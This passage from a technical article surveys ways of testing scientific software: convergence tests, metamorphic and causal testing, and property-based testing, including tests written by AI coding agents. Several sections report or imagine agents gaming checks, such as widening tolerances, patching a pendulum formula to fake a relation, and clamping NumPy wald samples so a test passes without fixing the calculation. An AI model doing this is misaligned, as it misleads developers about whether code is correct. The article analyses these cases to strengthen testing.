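| Checks before the run only | 8 | 6% |
| Checks before the run and audit after it | 2 | 1.5% |

The last figure may be slightly too low, because Yang's list of troublesome inputs records three wrong results that the audit missed. Counting all three would give 2.2%. The 42% is hard to interpret because it depends on the mix of cases. Without the Judge, the system got 5 of the 12 development problems and 34 of the 72 outside tasks wrong. That leaves 17 failures among the 50 inputs designed to cause trouble, so the system failed less often on those inputs than on the scientists' ordinary problems.

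The 72 outside tasks are better evidence, since Yang did not use them to design the checks. With the Judge, 64 results (89%) were within tolerance, compared with 38 (53%) without it. The gap was widest on the hardest problems.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Correct with Judge | Correct without Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 18 | 100% | 78% |
| Standard | 30 | 90% | 57% |
| Research level | 24 | 79% | 29% |

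Six of the 64 successes came with a warning from the audit, and five of these were resolved after someone consulted an expert. Of the eight other tasks, the Judge rightly refused three because they had no well-defined solution and refused two more because the wording was ambiguous. Two ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer. The 89% success rate slightly understates the system's performance because it counts the three correct refusals as failures.

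It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from the checks themselves, since some of it might come from trying again. A plan that fails the checks gets another attempt, and the successful tasks needed between one and two redesigns on average. None of the comparison systems got the same number of extra attempts without the Judge.

Twelve scientists at 12 institutions each submitted six problems they had already solved with specialist software. A coordinator from outside Yang's company collected the problems before the system ran any of them. The scientists supplied their own solutions as the reference and judged the results. This is a realistic test of whether the system can reproduce expert work, but any error in a scientist's solution would be treated as correct. Each task had one set of inputs, so the study measured agreement at 72 reference settings. It did not test whether any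 of the generated programs would still work if the temperature, geometry or material changed.

Yang is the paper's only author and the sole founder of the company that develops the system. The paper doesn't name the scientists. Three outside researchers repeated the experiment, but only on the 12 development problems, where success was expected. The paper also lists the model as Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one place and the much older Claude 3.5 Sonnet in another, so it is unclear which one produced the results. The large gap on the outside tasks is encouraging, but independent researchers need to repeat that test.

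### Right equation, wrong solution

Both silent failures that Yang counts occurred near a bifurcation, a point where a small change in a parameter changes the number or kind of solutions. A thin rod under a growing load is a simple example. The rod stays straight until the load passes a critical value, then buckles to one side. Above that value, the straight rod still satisfies the equations exactly, but it is unstable. A solver that starts with a perfectly straight rod may therefore return that solution instead of the buckled one.

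In one of Yang's two cases, the solver kept the symmetrical solution to a buckling problem. In the other, it produced the wrong flow pattern near the speed at which the pattern changes. Refining the grid might not help in such cases, because the program may converge at the right rate to a solution that would not last in nature.

Yang says the Judge can't detect the danger because it examines each problem only at the given parameters. One proposed check changes the parameters by 5% in each direction and flags the result if it changes by more than half. Another runs the solver five times with slightly disturbed starting or boundary conditions. For the rod, a tiny sideways push would be enough to start the buckling. Yang has not yet implemented either check, so nobody knows how many false alarms they would produce.

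### A solver that fails only in slow flow

Ka Wai Ho's gas-dynamics code *Aether.jl* shows why testers should sometimes vary a physical parameter as well as the grid. Ho logged 60 agent sessions between 8 July and 30 August 2026. Ho accepted the work from 20 without correction, changed the design in 12, corrected or redirected the code during review in 27, and reverted one completely.

Ho let the agents write the test scripts but decided what each test should check and approved every tolerance. Otherwise, an agent could have made a test pass by widening the tolerance even though the code had lost its order of accuracy. For convergence tests, Ho measured the order, confirmed that it matched theory, and then set the pass mark just below the measured value.

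The main published convergence test follows a smooth magnetic wave that should return to its starting state unchanged. One combination of methods reached order 2.7 and another reached 2.4. The first should formally reach 3, and Ho attributes the shortfall to limiters, parts of the code that suppress false ripples near sharp changes. Limiters commonly have this effect, and a tester could confirm the explanation by turning them off for this test and checking whether the order rises to 3.

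The pressure term that an agent left out of this code belonged to its Riemann solver, which calculates how much gas, momentum and energy pass between neighbouring cells. Ordinary Riemann solvers add artificial damping to keep the calculation stable. This damping is much too strong in slow flow, because it stays proportional to the speed of sound while the real pressure differences shrink with the square of the Mach number (the flow speed divided by the speed of sound). The published solver reduces the damping when the flow is slow, but without the pressure term that reduction cancelled out.

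The standard shock tests did not reveal this fault because they use flow near or above the speed of sound, where the reduction makes little difference. The program would probably also have passed a grid refinement test in fast flow, since without its special correction it was still an ordinary solver that converges. Ho found the fault by comparing the algebra with the original paper line by line.

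One test in Ho's suite, the Taylor–Green vortex, should expose it. The vortex is a pattern of swirling gas that breaks up into smaller and smaller swirls. Ho ran it at Mach 0.1 and Mach 0.01 on the same grid of 128 × 128 × 128 cells. Once the tester allows for the different speeds, the two runs should lose energy in the same way, so the tester can compare them with each other instead of with an exact solution.

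| Solver | Change in energy loss between Mach 0.1 and Mach 0.01 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Peak 32% higher, and reached in half the scaled time |
| With the correction for slow flow | At most 1% of the peak throughout the run |

Ho does not report running this test on the faulty version. But if the missing term cancelled the correction, that version should have behaved much like the ordinary solver, and a tolerance of 5% would have caught the fault, though a tolerance of 50% on the peak would not.

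### Checking how the error changes with a parameter

For an ordinary solver in slow flow, the relative error behaves roughly like

E ≈ Chᵖ/M,

where M is the Mach number. A refinement test at one Mach number measures p and gives the expected value, while the factor 1/M disappears into the constant. To see that factor, the tester has to keep the grid fixed and change M. Going from Mach 0.1 to Mach 0.01 should make the error about ten times larger, as long as it is still small. For a solver with the correction, the error should hardly change.

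The calculation resembles the one for the order of accuracy. If a program has errors E₁ and E₂ at two values a₁ and a₂ of some parameter, the observed exponent is

q = log(E₁/E₂)/log(a₁/a₂).

The small-angle pendulum formula is 0.0625% low at an amplitude of 0.1 radian and 1.56% low at 0.5 radian. The error is 25 times larger at five times the amplitude, so the exponent q is 2. This indicates a missing term proportional to the square of the amplitude, which is the α²/16 term in Villarino's series. A sweep of random settings would also show that the program is wrong, but the exponent gives a clue to the cause. The test takes only a few runs if the tester knows what the exponent should be for correct code.

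This approach suits any parameter for which theory predicts the effect on the error. Examples might be the Mach number or viscosity in a flow solver, or plate thickness in a structural program. Yang's troublesome inputs include rubber-like materials that hardly change in volume when squeezed. Some finite element methods that work well for steel make such materials far too stiff. A tester could approach the incompressible limit in steps and see if the error stays under control. In Yang's case, a nearly incompressible material passed the checks before the run, and only the later audit flagged the result.

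### Where convergence tests have little to offer

At a shock, where pressure and density jump almost instantly, every scheme falls to first-order accuracy, so a program with a mistake that reduces it to first order can converge as fast as a correct one. Testers can still compare the position and strength of the shock with a known solution, or check a property that should hold exactly. Ho simulated an implosion that is symmetrical about a diagonal line, and after thousands of steps the densities on the two sides still matched in every stored digit. This rules out a mistake that affects only one direction, but not one that affects both equally.

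Chaotic flows are also difficult to test because tiny differences grow exponentially. Suppose an error grows tenfold every second. Halving the time step of a second-order method makes the initial error four times smaller, but keeps the result accurate for only another 0.6 seconds. On a long run, two grids will give completely different swirls even when the code is correct. The tester has to stop the run early or compare averages such as the total energy loss, which often converge less cleanly.

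Some approximations don't depend on the grid. A simulation of air flowing past a wing needs an outer boundary, and placing it too close to the wing changes the answer. Roache points out that this error remains however fine the grid becomes. A manufactured solution won't reveal it, because the tester gives the program the exact values at the boundary. The usual check is to move the boundary further away and see if the result changes.

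A convergence test also covers only the options that were switched on when it ran. For ordinary gas flow, Ho's code offers six ways of reconstructing values between cells, four Riemann solvers, three explicit time-stepping methods and three coordinate systems. That makes 216 combinations, not counting magnetic fields or dust. The published measurement of convergence order for the magnetic wave covers two combinations, though the full test suite includes many other problems. Testing every method and every pair of methods at least once is feasible, but could miss a fault that occurs only when three particular choices are combined.

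The same applies to parameter ranges. Roache wrote in an earlier article that it would take some strange coding to defeat a successful grid convergence test, and gave as a possible example a limit on a parameter's range that the test never reached. Such code may be less unusual when agents write it. An agent repairing a crash might well add a line that caps a temperature or switches to a simpler formula above some value. A manufactured solution that stays below that threshold would still pass the convergence test, so the tester should choose solutions that cross any such threshold in the code.

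The remaining obstacle is computing time. In three dimensions, halving the grid spacing gives eight times as many cells and usually requires twice as many time steps, so each finer grid takes about 16 times as long to run. If the coarsest of four grids takes one minute, all four together take about three days, and the finest accounts for 94% of that time. A manufactured solution doesn't need a realistic domain or a production-sized grid, because a smooth solution on a small box can run the same lines of code. The two or three coarsest grids are often enough if the solution is strong enough for every term to affect the result noticeably.

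## Simulation models with no known right answer

Convergence tests rely on a theory that predicts how a solver's error should shrink. A program like Covasim, which simulates thousands of people infecting one another, has no such theory and no exact solution to compare it with. But its users still know how some changes should affect the results. If they make the virus more contagious and change nothing else, more people should catch it.

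Metamorphic testing makes use of this kind of knowledge. The tester runs the program once (the source run), changes the input in a chosen way, runs it again (the follow-up run), and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. The rule linking them is a metamorphic relation. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2020), in *Automated identification of metamorphic test scenarios for an ocean-modeling application*, write it as

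f(g(X)) = h(f(X)),

where f is the program, X is its input, g is the change to the input and h is the change that should follow in the output. Many useful relations give only the direction of the change, so an inequality replaces the equals sign.

### Getting more out of tests that pass

Chen, Cheung and Yiu introduced the method in *Metamorphic Testing* (1998) because testers tend to ignore a test once it has passed. They proposed assuming that the program still contains an error and using the passed test to design new ones that might reveal it.

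One of their examples is a program that finds a number in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry and discarding the half that can't contain the number. A small slip makes it skip one entry too many whenever it moves to the upper half. In the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40, it correctly finds 25 in sixth place. The neighbouring numbers, 18 and 40, should then be in fifth and seventh place, but the program reports both as missing.

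It is easy to look up the right answer in a list of seven numbers. The shortest route through a large network is much harder to check, but if every road runs both ways, the route from A to B must be as long as the route from B to A. Srinivasan and Kanewala (2021), in *Metamorphic Relation Prioritization for Effective Regression Testing*, cite later work that exposed a fault in Google's map navigation by swapping the origin and the destination. (With one-way streets the two lengths can legitimately differ, so a tester would have to allow for that.)

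A third example is Gaussian elimination, which solves a set of linear equations by removing one unknown at a time. Swapping two of the equations can't change the solution, but it can change the order in which the program works through them. An error that didn't affect the result before the swap may therefore affect it afterward.

Scientific programs offer several kinds of relation:

| Type | Change to the input | What should happen |
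|---|---|---|
| Change of units | Give a pendulum's length and gravity in feet instead of metres | The period in seconds stays the same |
| Symmetry | Rotate a molecule | The distances between its atoms stay the same |
| Conservation | Double the rain falling on a dry catchment | Runoff, seepage, evaporation and stored water together double |
| Superposition | Apply two small loads to a beam separately | The two deflections add up to the deflection under both loads |
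| Monotone response | Make a virus more contagious | More people catch it, on average |
| Limiting behaviour | Lower the chance of infection towards zero | New infections fall towards zero |

Even exact relations need a tolerance for rounding. Kanewala and Chen, in a later article also titled *Metamorphic Testing*, test a matrix multiplication program by splitting the matrix B into B₁ + B₂ and checking that AB = AB₁ + AB₂. Their sample script fills B₁ with random decimals and checks for exact equality, so a correct program could fail because of a difference in the last digit.

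### Relations that change the right parameter

The small-angle pendulum program passes the change-of-units test and the test that quadrupling the length doubles the period. Neither test varies the amplitude, so no number of tests like these can reveal that the program ignores amplitude. A test that a wider swing takes longer exposes the fault immediately because it compares periods at different amplitudes.

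The version with one more term of the series, T₀(1 + α²/16), also satisfies that relation, although its error exceeds the 0.1% tolerance over half the range. To catch this error, the tester needs a relation that specifies how much longer the swing should take.

Gauss's procedure, which Villarino uses to calculate the exact period, supplies one. At an amplitude of 1.5 radians, its first step turns the numbers 1 and 0.731689 into 0.865844 and 0.855388, which converge to the same value as the original pair. Dividing both by 0.865844 gives 1 and 0.987924, which are the starting numbers for an amplitude of 0.311 radian. The period at 1.5 radians must therefore be 1/0.865844, or 1.155, times the period at 0.311 radian. The tester doesn't need to know either period. Any other amplitude can be paired with a second one in the same way.

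| Test | T₀ | T₀(1 + α²/16) | Exact formula with 6.6 typed instead of 2π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times the length doubles the period | pass | pass | pass |
| A wider swing takes longer | fail | pass | pass |
| Period at 1.5 radians is 1.155 times the period at 0.311 | fail, 13% short | fail, 1.8% short | pass |
| Known period at 0.1 radian, to within 0.1% | pass | pass | fail |

The last column shows that wrong code can satisfy a true relation, which is a common objection to metamorphic testing. The typing error makes every period 5% too long, so it cancels whenever the tester divides one period by another. A single known answer is enough to catch it. The reference test and the third relation each miss at least one of the three faults, but together they catch all three.

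### Relations from a manual and a user forum

Metamorphic relations are also hard to think of for a program with hundreds of variables. Lin, Peng and colleagues (2021), in *Finding Metamorphic Relations for Scientific Software*, tried to automate the search for SWMM, the US Environmental Protection Agency's stormwater model. SWMM calculates how much rain runs off urban land and how polluted the runoff is. The version they studied has 46,291 lines of code and a 353-page manual.

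Their method has three steps:

1. A classifier picks out the input and output variables from the manual.
2. A second program searches more than 17,000 posts in a user forum for changes that people mention together, such as an increase in one variable and a decrease in another. Each such pair becomes a candidate relation.
3. The candidates go through SWMM's existing regression tests, which developers use to check that an update hasn't changed the results. A candidate survives if at least 95% of the test inputs agree with it.

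This produced 62 candidates, of which 32 survived. The first step was fairly unreliable. The best classifier's F-score, which combines missed variables and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, was only 0.40 for inputs and 0.50 for outputs. Still, Peng, Lin and colleagues found in *I/O Associations in Scientific Software* that the input–output pairs suggested by the manual and by the forum were positively correlated, so the two sources support each other to some extent.

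One of Lin and colleagues' example relations, that more depression storage leads to more runoff, seems reversed. Depression storage is rain that collects in puddles and hollows instead of running off, so increasing it should reduce runoff. The tests may have changed something else at the same time, or the relation may be a misprint, but a hydrologist would have questioned it either way.

The third step has a more general weakness because it uses the program under test to decide which relations are true. Applied to the small-angle pendulum program, the same filter would keep "the amplitude makes no difference" and throw out "a wider swing takes longer". Relations found this way are better suited to checking that a new version behaves like the old one. Hiremath and colleagues make this point about relations that have no physical meaning but hold for a particular program. Such a check could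 be useful when an agent translates old code into a faster language, as long as nobody takes a pass as evidence that the old code was right.

### An ocean that wraps around

Physical symmetries don't depend on the code, so they avoid this circularity. Hiremath, Claus and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Automated Metamorphic Test Identification for Ocean System Models*, demonstrate them on a small program that calculates ocean currents from the slope of the sea surface, and then their average kinetic energy. The right edge of the ocean grid joins the left, and the top joins the bottom. One version of the program handles this correctly and the other leaves it out.

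The faulty version passed most of the symmetry tests. The energy it computed didn't change when Hiremath and colleagues reversed the map in either direction, swapped the two axes or rescaled the physical constants together. The energy changed only when they shifted the whole map sideways or up and down, so that whatever left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge.

For example, suppose four points in a ring have sea levels of 0, 1, 4 and 3, and the program is meant to add up the squared differences between neighbours. The correct total includes the squared difference between the last point and the first, but the faulty program leaves it out.

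| Sea levels | Correct total | Faulty total |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 4, 3 | 20 | 11 |
| Reversed: 3, 4, 1, 0 | 20 | 11 |
| Shifted by one: 3, 0, 1, 4 | 20 | 19 |

Reversing the ring leaves the same two points at the ends, so the faulty program omits the same step both times. Shifting the ring puts a different pair at the ends, so the program omits a different step.

Hiremath and colleagues list two general limits of the method: a program that is wrong in a consistent way can pass, and a failure doesn't show where the mistake is. The pattern of failures can help locate it, though. A program that passes every symmetry test except the shifts probably handles edges incorrectly.

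They also propose letting a computer search for symmetries. The search tries combinations of stretches, rotations and shifts of the input. It favors those that leave the output the same, and heavily penalizes any that are close to one it has already found or to changing nothing. The search found several relations, but Hiremath and colleagues suspect that these are chains of simpler symmetries and will be difficult to interpret. A search run on the faulty version would not find the sideways shift, because that version doesn't have the symmetry, so an oceanographer reading the list would have to notice that the shift was missing.

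### When the relation is wrong

For a simulation that uses random numbers, testers repeat each run with different random seeds and compare averages. With 30 runs at each of two settings, they have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a difference one-third that size takes about nine times as many runs.

Clark and colleagues applied this to a program that draws random straight lines across a square window and counts the polygons they form. An intensity setting, I, controls the number of lines. According to a relation from an earlier study, doubling I should quadruple the number of polygons per unit area, whatever the size of the window. In a window of width 1, raising I from 1 to 2 multiplied that number by only 2.6.

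They list this among the bugs they found, while also suggesting that the relation should apply only above some minimum window size. A short calculation supports the second reading. Each new line adds one polygon, plus one more for every line it crosses inside the window, so the number of polygons is 1 + lines + crossings. In a window of width w there are on average 4Iw lines and πI²w² crossings. Dividing by the area gives the number of polygons per unit area:

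πI² + 4I/w + 1/w².

Only the first term quadruples when I doubles. The others come from the edges of the window and become small when the window is large. The formula's predictions are close to what Clark and colleagues measured:

| Window width | Predicted increase from I = 1 to I = 2 | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 times | 2.59 times |
| 2 | 3.12 times | 3.04 times |
| 5 | 3.57 times | 3.67 times |
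| 10 | 3.77 times | 3.83 times |

So the program seems to be right, and the relation is an approximation for large windows. An agent told to make the original test pass would have had to break working code. When a relation fails, it is worth deriving it again before changing the program.

Covasim had a real bug that showed up when Clark and colleagues compared two vaccination policies. They simulated 50,000 people for 50 days, 30 times with vaccines for everyone and 30 times with priority for the elderly. They expected the second policy to cause more infections, because younger people spread the virus more, and infections did rise by about 2,400. They also expected it to use fewer doses, but the number of people vaccinated rose by about 483,500, nearly ten times the number of people in the simulation. The developers fixed the bug in the next version. According to the change log, a rescaling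 step had been erasing people's vaccination status.

A check that the number of vaccinated people never exceeds the population would have caught this bug in one run instead of two. But Covasim's existing vaccine tests only drew graphs for someone to look at. Writing down a relation at least made the testers compare the number of doses with what they expected.

### Using runs that already exist

Repeating every run 30 times soon takes a lot of computing time. Covasim can simulate 156 locations with different ages and household sizes. To measure how much a more contagious variant increases infections in each one, a tester would need 30 × 2 × 156 = 9,360 runs. At one to two minutes each, these runs would take 156 to 312 hours on the laptop that Clark and colleagues used.

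Their alternative, causal testing, estimates the same effects from runs made for another purpose. A simple comparison of such runs can mix two effects, for example if the runs for one country use a more contagious variant and that country also has larger households. Clark and colleagues therefore draw a diagram of which variables influence which, and use it to work out what a statistical model has to adjust for, in this case people's susceptibility and their contacts at home, school and work.

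They tried this on 4,680 runs in which each location had mostly one variant, and compared the estimates with the full set of 9,360 runs.

| Method | Typical error in the estimated effect |
|---|---|
| One estimate for all locations | 20% |
| Separate estimates, each from one location's own runs | 52% |
| Causal model | 5.5% |

The causal model's error was still about 6% with only 200 of the runs, chosen at random. Doing only 200 runs would reduce the computing time to between three and seven hours.

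Using so few runs could make it easy to miss a fault that affects a single country. Two hundred runs over 156 locations is little more than one run each, and the model fills the gaps by assuming that similar locations behave similarly. The method is good for checking that a parameter has roughly the right effect overall, but a tester who needs to know that every location works still has to run every location.

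Clark and colleagues also tested a model of the electrical signal in a heart cell. They used 200 runs to check how six inputs change the signal's length. They expected three inputs to shorten it, one to lengthen it and two to have no significant effect, and all six did as expected. However, these expectations came from an earlier study that had run the same model, so a mistake in the model's equations could have affected both studies' results.

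### How many planted faults do relations catch?

Researchers measure how well relations detect faults by planting faults in a program, usually with a tool that makes small changes to the code. Kanewala and Chen report two such studies, one on a program that works out the structure of large molecules from how they scatter X-rays, and one on a simulation of light passing through living tissue. Lin and colleagues planted faults in SWMM for the same purpose.

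| Program | Relations | Planted faults | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray scattering | Predicted by machine learning | 212 | 191 (90%) |
| Light in tissue | 5 | 150 | 135 (90%) |
| SWMM | Top 10 of 32 | 500 | Over 70% |

The X-ray result is especially useful because experts had previously checked the program by deciding whether its output looked right. When Kanewala and Chen showed them output from the faulty versions, they didn't recognise it as wrong. The relations caught all 19 faults in a function that calculates distances between atoms, 45 of 54 in one that measures the size of a group of atoms, and 127 of 139 in the main scattering function.

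Relations have also exposed faults that no one had deliberately inserted. One of the five relations for the light simulation exposed mistakes, which the developers then corrected. In another study that Kanewala and Chen describe, testing two epidemic models against 11 relations revealed an error in how one model produced its output.

Still, tests that catch 90% of planted faults may miss the mistakes that matter most in scientific code. A tool that changes one symbol at a time will rarely delete a whole physical term, as in the small-angle pendulum program. Many of its changes also have large effects that almost any test would catch. Removing terms from the equations one by one as well would give a more relevant score.

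A few relations often catch most of the faults. Srinivasan and Kanewala say that testers typically use five to nine, and that some of these tend to catch the same faults. They propose choosing first the relation that caught the most faults in the previous version of the program, then the one that caught the most of the remaining faults, and so on. For some of the programs they tested, this reduced the number of relations worth running from eight to four. It also shortened the average time to find a fault by up to 68% compared with running the relations in random order.

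A new program has no earlier faults to learn from. Srinivasan and Kanewala cite a study of shortest-path programs which found that knowing the subject wasn't enough to pick good relations. The best relations made the second run go through the code differently from the first, as swapping two equations does in Gaussian elimination. Srinivasan and Kanewala also tried ranking relations by how much of the code their runs execute. This worked better than a random order but less well than using past faults. This ranking would not have helped with the pendulum, because the missing term has no code to execute.

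### Asking a language model for relations

Writing good metamorphic relations often takes deep knowledge of the field, according to *Model Assisted Refinement of Metamorphic Relations for Scientific Software* (2025). Language models are an obvious source of suggestions because they are trained on a great deal of physics and biology. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) cites a large study of whether language models can discover relations, work on finding the relevant variables in scientific software, and relations that GPT wrote for simulations of self-driving cars. *MR-Coupler* (2026) generates complete metamorphic tests by analyzing how a program's functions depend on each other.

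A tester needs to know what share of a model's suggested relations are valid and how many faults they catch, preferably faults that the existing tests miss. A model asked for ten relations for the pendulum might give nine correct ones about length, gravity and units, none of which would find the missing amplitude term. *BioTester* shows how to build a benchmark for fault detection. Its developers took working functions from real bioinformatics tools and tried to plant five kinds of fault in each, including changed constants and altered comparisons.

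It also matters what the model sees. If it reads the faulty pendulum code first, it may well suggest that the period doesn't depend on the amplitude. Working from the equations or the manual makes that less likely. A sensible procedure would be:

1. Give the model the equations and the intended range of each input, but not the code.
2. Ask for a derivation of each relation and the conditions under which it holds. This might have caught the problem with small windows in the polygon program.
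3. Check that the set includes at least one relation that changes each input, and prefer relations that predict the size of the effect.
4. Plant faults in the program and drop the relations that catch nothing new.

An agent that can see the relations may also satisfy them without fixing the underlying problem. *From Principles to Practice* describes a similar case involving a trained model that interprets satellite images of farmland. One relation required the output to change in a consistent direction as a measure of greenness increased, and the model violated it in 47.2% of 5,000 cases despite scoring well on the standard accuracy measure. The developers added a rule that corrects the output afterwards. This may be reasonable in a finished product, but satisfying the relation then shows only that the rule works.

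A coding agent could do the same to the pendulum by multiplying the small-angle formula by 1 + 0.001α. Wider swings would then take very slightly longer, but the program would be almost as wrong as before. Testing the relation between 1.5 and 0.311 radians would expose this patch, but an agent that knew the two amplitudes could fake that relation too. Drawing a new amplitude for every test and calculating the matching amplitude with Gauss's procedure makes the relation much harder to fake.

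## Generated inputs that try to break a stated rule

In property-based testing, the tester writes a property, which is a rule that must hold for every valid input, and a generator, which produces those inputs automatically. When the testing tool finds an input that breaks the rule, it tries simpler versions and reports the simplest one it finds that still fails, a process called shrinking. The property can be a rule about a single output or a relation between two runs.

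QuickCheck, which Koen Claessen and John Hughes published in 2000 for Haskell, made the method popular. Hypothesis later brought it to Python. MacIver and Hatfield-Dodds (2019), in *Hypothesis*, explain that users of older tools often had to write their own code to recognise valid inputs and shrink failing ones. Hypothesis stores every test case in one common format and shrinks the stored version, so the smaller inputs still come from the generator and stay valid.

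### A pendulum failure, shrunk

Gauss's procedure supplies a property for the pendulum program. The exact period is T₀/M, and M always lies between the two numbers that the procedure is averaging. After one step those numbers are (1 + cos(α/2))/2 and √cos(α/2), so the period T must satisfy

2T₀/(1 + cos(α/2)) ≤ T ≤ T₀/√cos(α/2).

At 1.5 radians, the limits are 15.5% and 16.9% above T₀. If the test allows 0.1% beyond either limit, it catches all three faulty programs from the previous section: the small-angle formula, the version with one more term, and the exact formula with 6.6 typed instead of 2π.

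Suppose the generator draws lengths from 0.1 to 10 metres, gravity from 1 to 25 m/s² and amplitudes from 0 to 1.5 radians. The small-angle program will probably fail on the first draw. The table shows how a simple procedure would shrink that failing input. Hypothesis uses a more elaborate procedure, so its steps would differ.

| Change tried | Length | Gravity | Amplitude | Result | Formula is low by |
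|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First failure | 7.31 | 3.72 | 1.284 | fail | 10.2% |
| Length to 1 | 1 | 3.72 | 1.284 | fail, keep | 10.2% |
| Gravity to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.284 | fail, keep | 10.2% |
| Amplitude to 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | pass, undo | 0% |
| Amplitude to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | fail, keep | 6.2% |
| Halve amplitude | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | fail, keep | 1.6% |
| Halve amplitude | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | fail, keep | 0.4% |
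| Halve amplitude | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | pass, undo | 0.1% |

The tool would report a length of 1, gravity of 1 and an amplitude of 0.25 radians. The test still fails with length and gravity both simplified to 1, so the developer should look at the amplitude. But the error in this example is only 0.4%, so a developer might well conclude that the tolerance is too tight, even though the same program's result is 13.9% too low at 1.5 radians.

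A minimal failing example doesn't show whether a bug is subtle or serious, which *Falsify your Software* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2020) calls the "threshold problem". Hypothesis can also search for larger errors if the test gives it a score to maximize, such as the percentage error. Contributors to Astropy, an astronomy library, did this when testing conversions between time scales. They found that converting a time and then converting it back could shift it by up to 20 microseconds over several centuries, which is far too much for pulsar studies that last for decades.

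### What is different about numerical code

Generated inputs are stranger than the ones a scientist would choose, and some of them break rules that are true in algebra. Adding b to a and then subtracting a should give b, but in standard 64-bit floating-point arithmetic, with a = 10¹⁶ and b = 1, the result is 0. The tester has to decide whether that counts as a fault, and then either set a tolerance that grows with the size of the inputs or limit the range of inputs.

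The property to test needs more careful choice when inputs are ill-conditioned, meaning that a tiny change in the input produces a large change in the answer. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.0001y = 2.0001 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. Changing 2.0001 to 2.0002 moves the solution to x = 0, y = 2. In more extreme cases, rounding alone can move the answer this far, so a correct solver would fail a test that compares x and y with their known values. It is safer to test whether the computed solution nearly satisfies the equations.

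Strange inputs also expose real faults. Hatfield-Dodds's example is softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into probabilities by raising e to the power of each number and dividing by the total. A simple version passed a test on the numbers 0 to 4. When Hypothesis generated inputs to check that the probabilities add up to 1, the check failed almost instantly, and Hypothesis shrank the failing input to a list containing only 710. The computer can't store a number as large as e⁷¹⁰, so the program divided infinity by infinity. Subtracting the largest number in the list from every number before calculating the powers fixes this.

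In another of Hatfield-Dodds's cases, the test data hid a fault. A faster mode of einsum, a NumPy function that multiplies and sums arrays, was supposed to check whether an array had a dimension of length 1, but it mistakenly checked whether the array contained the number 1. NumPy's test used arrays filled with ones, so the wrong check gave the right answer for the array that had a dimension of length 1. A property test that varies both the shapes and the contents of the arrays distinguishes the two conditions.

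Generators for scientific code also have to respect physical constraints. For example, the fractions of three gases in a mixture must add up to 1. A generator can ensure this by drawing three positive numbers and dividing each by their sum. This is better than drawing three random numbers and keeping only the sets that add up to 1, which would reject almost every set.

Slow programs limit how many inputs the tool can try. Hypothesis draws 100 inputs by default, and running them all takes 30 seconds at the speed of CLASS-PT but more than four days for a simulation that takes an hour per run. Each attempt to shrink a failing input requires another run, and the pendulum example needed seven. Testers can run these tests with a coarse grid or a small simulated population, or test only the fast functions inside a slow program.

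### An agent that writes the properties

This method is less popular than testing by example, partly because good properties are hard to think of. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, gave the job to Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.1. The agent read a module's code and documentation, proposed properties, wrote Hypothesis tests and ran them. When a test failed, it decided whether the fault was in the code or the test. Its instructions allowed only properties that were explicitly claimed for the code.

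The agent worked through 933 modules from 100 Python packages and wrote 984 bug reports. This took 137 hours of running time and cost $5,474, or $5.56 per report. Two of the researchers then judged a random sample of 50 reports. They considered 28 (56%) valid, and 16 of those (32% of the sample) worth sending to the developers. With a sample this small, the true share of valid reports could be anywhere from 42% to 70%. The two reviewers agreed only modestly in their initial judgements, so even people found it hard to tell what counted as a bug.

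Maaz and colleagues put the cost at $9.93 per valid bug by assuming that 56% of all the reports were valid. But the sample came from the 80% of reports that the model had ranked highest. If the remaining fifth contained no valid bugs, the cost would be $12.42. Human review is a larger expense. *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, a later account of the project by Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, says that three experts reviewed the high-priority reports, at an average of an hour per bug, and that the team then checked the reports again.

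Better ranking helps identify the valid reports. Opus 4.1 scored all the reports with an improved rubric, and 18 of the 21 that received full marks were valid.

Three of the five bugs that the researchers first chose to report would have shown up on almost any input. For example, one function gave every list the same hash, and another left out the closing bracket of every colour code. In both cases, the agent's main contribution was therefore to state a rule that nobody had checked. The fourth bug, in NumPy, appeared only with unusual inputs.

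### Negative numbers from a positive distribution

NumPy's wald function draws random numbers from the Wald distribution, which describes, for example, how long a drifting particle takes to reach a given point. The user supplies a mean and a scale, and every sample should be positive. The agent's test drew means from 10⁸ to 10¹⁵ and scales from 0.1 to 10, took 1,000 samples at each setting and required them all to be at least 0. The test failed, and Hypothesis shrank the failing input to a mean of 10⁸ and a scale of about 1.1.

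Maaz and colleagues traced the error to catastrophic cancellation, in which subtracting two large, nearly equal numbers leaves mostly rounding error. The sampling formula in *Inverse Gaussian distribution* (another name for the same distribution) shows how this happens:

x = μ + μ²y/(2λ) − (μ/(2λ))√(4μλy + μ²y²),

where μ is the mean, λ is the scale and y is the square of a normal random number. Take μ = 10⁸, λ = 1 and y = 1. The first two terms add up to 5,000,000,100,000,000 and the third is almost exactly 1 less, so x should be about 1. At this size, however, the numbers that a computer can store are 1 apart, so rounding could easily turn the answer into 0 or 2. If y is 4, the terms are near 2 × 10¹⁶, where stored numbers are 4 apart. The right answer is 0.25, but the subtraction can give only 0 or a multiple of 4, which may be negative.

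A rearranged formula avoids the subtraction. With a = μy/(2λ), the same x is

x = μ/(1 + a + √(a² + 2a)).

For y = 1, this correctly gives 0.99999998. The researchers also wrote a more stable formula for NumPy, with a relative error nearly ten orders of magnitude smaller. The NumPy 2.3.4 release notes list the fix.

The agent had suggested a different repair, replacing any negative sample with 0. In another run on the same function, shown in Anthropic's *Property-Based Testing*, it suggested replacing bad values with the smallest positive number the computer can store. This patch would satisfy the rule that every sample is positive, but a sample that should be 0.25 would now be about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Like the constant 0.27 in CLAX-PT, it would make the test pass without correcting the calculation. The patch would fail a stronger property, that the average of λ/x over many samples from this distribution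 should be close to 1 + λ/μ, because a single value of 10⁻³⁰⁸ would make that average enormous.

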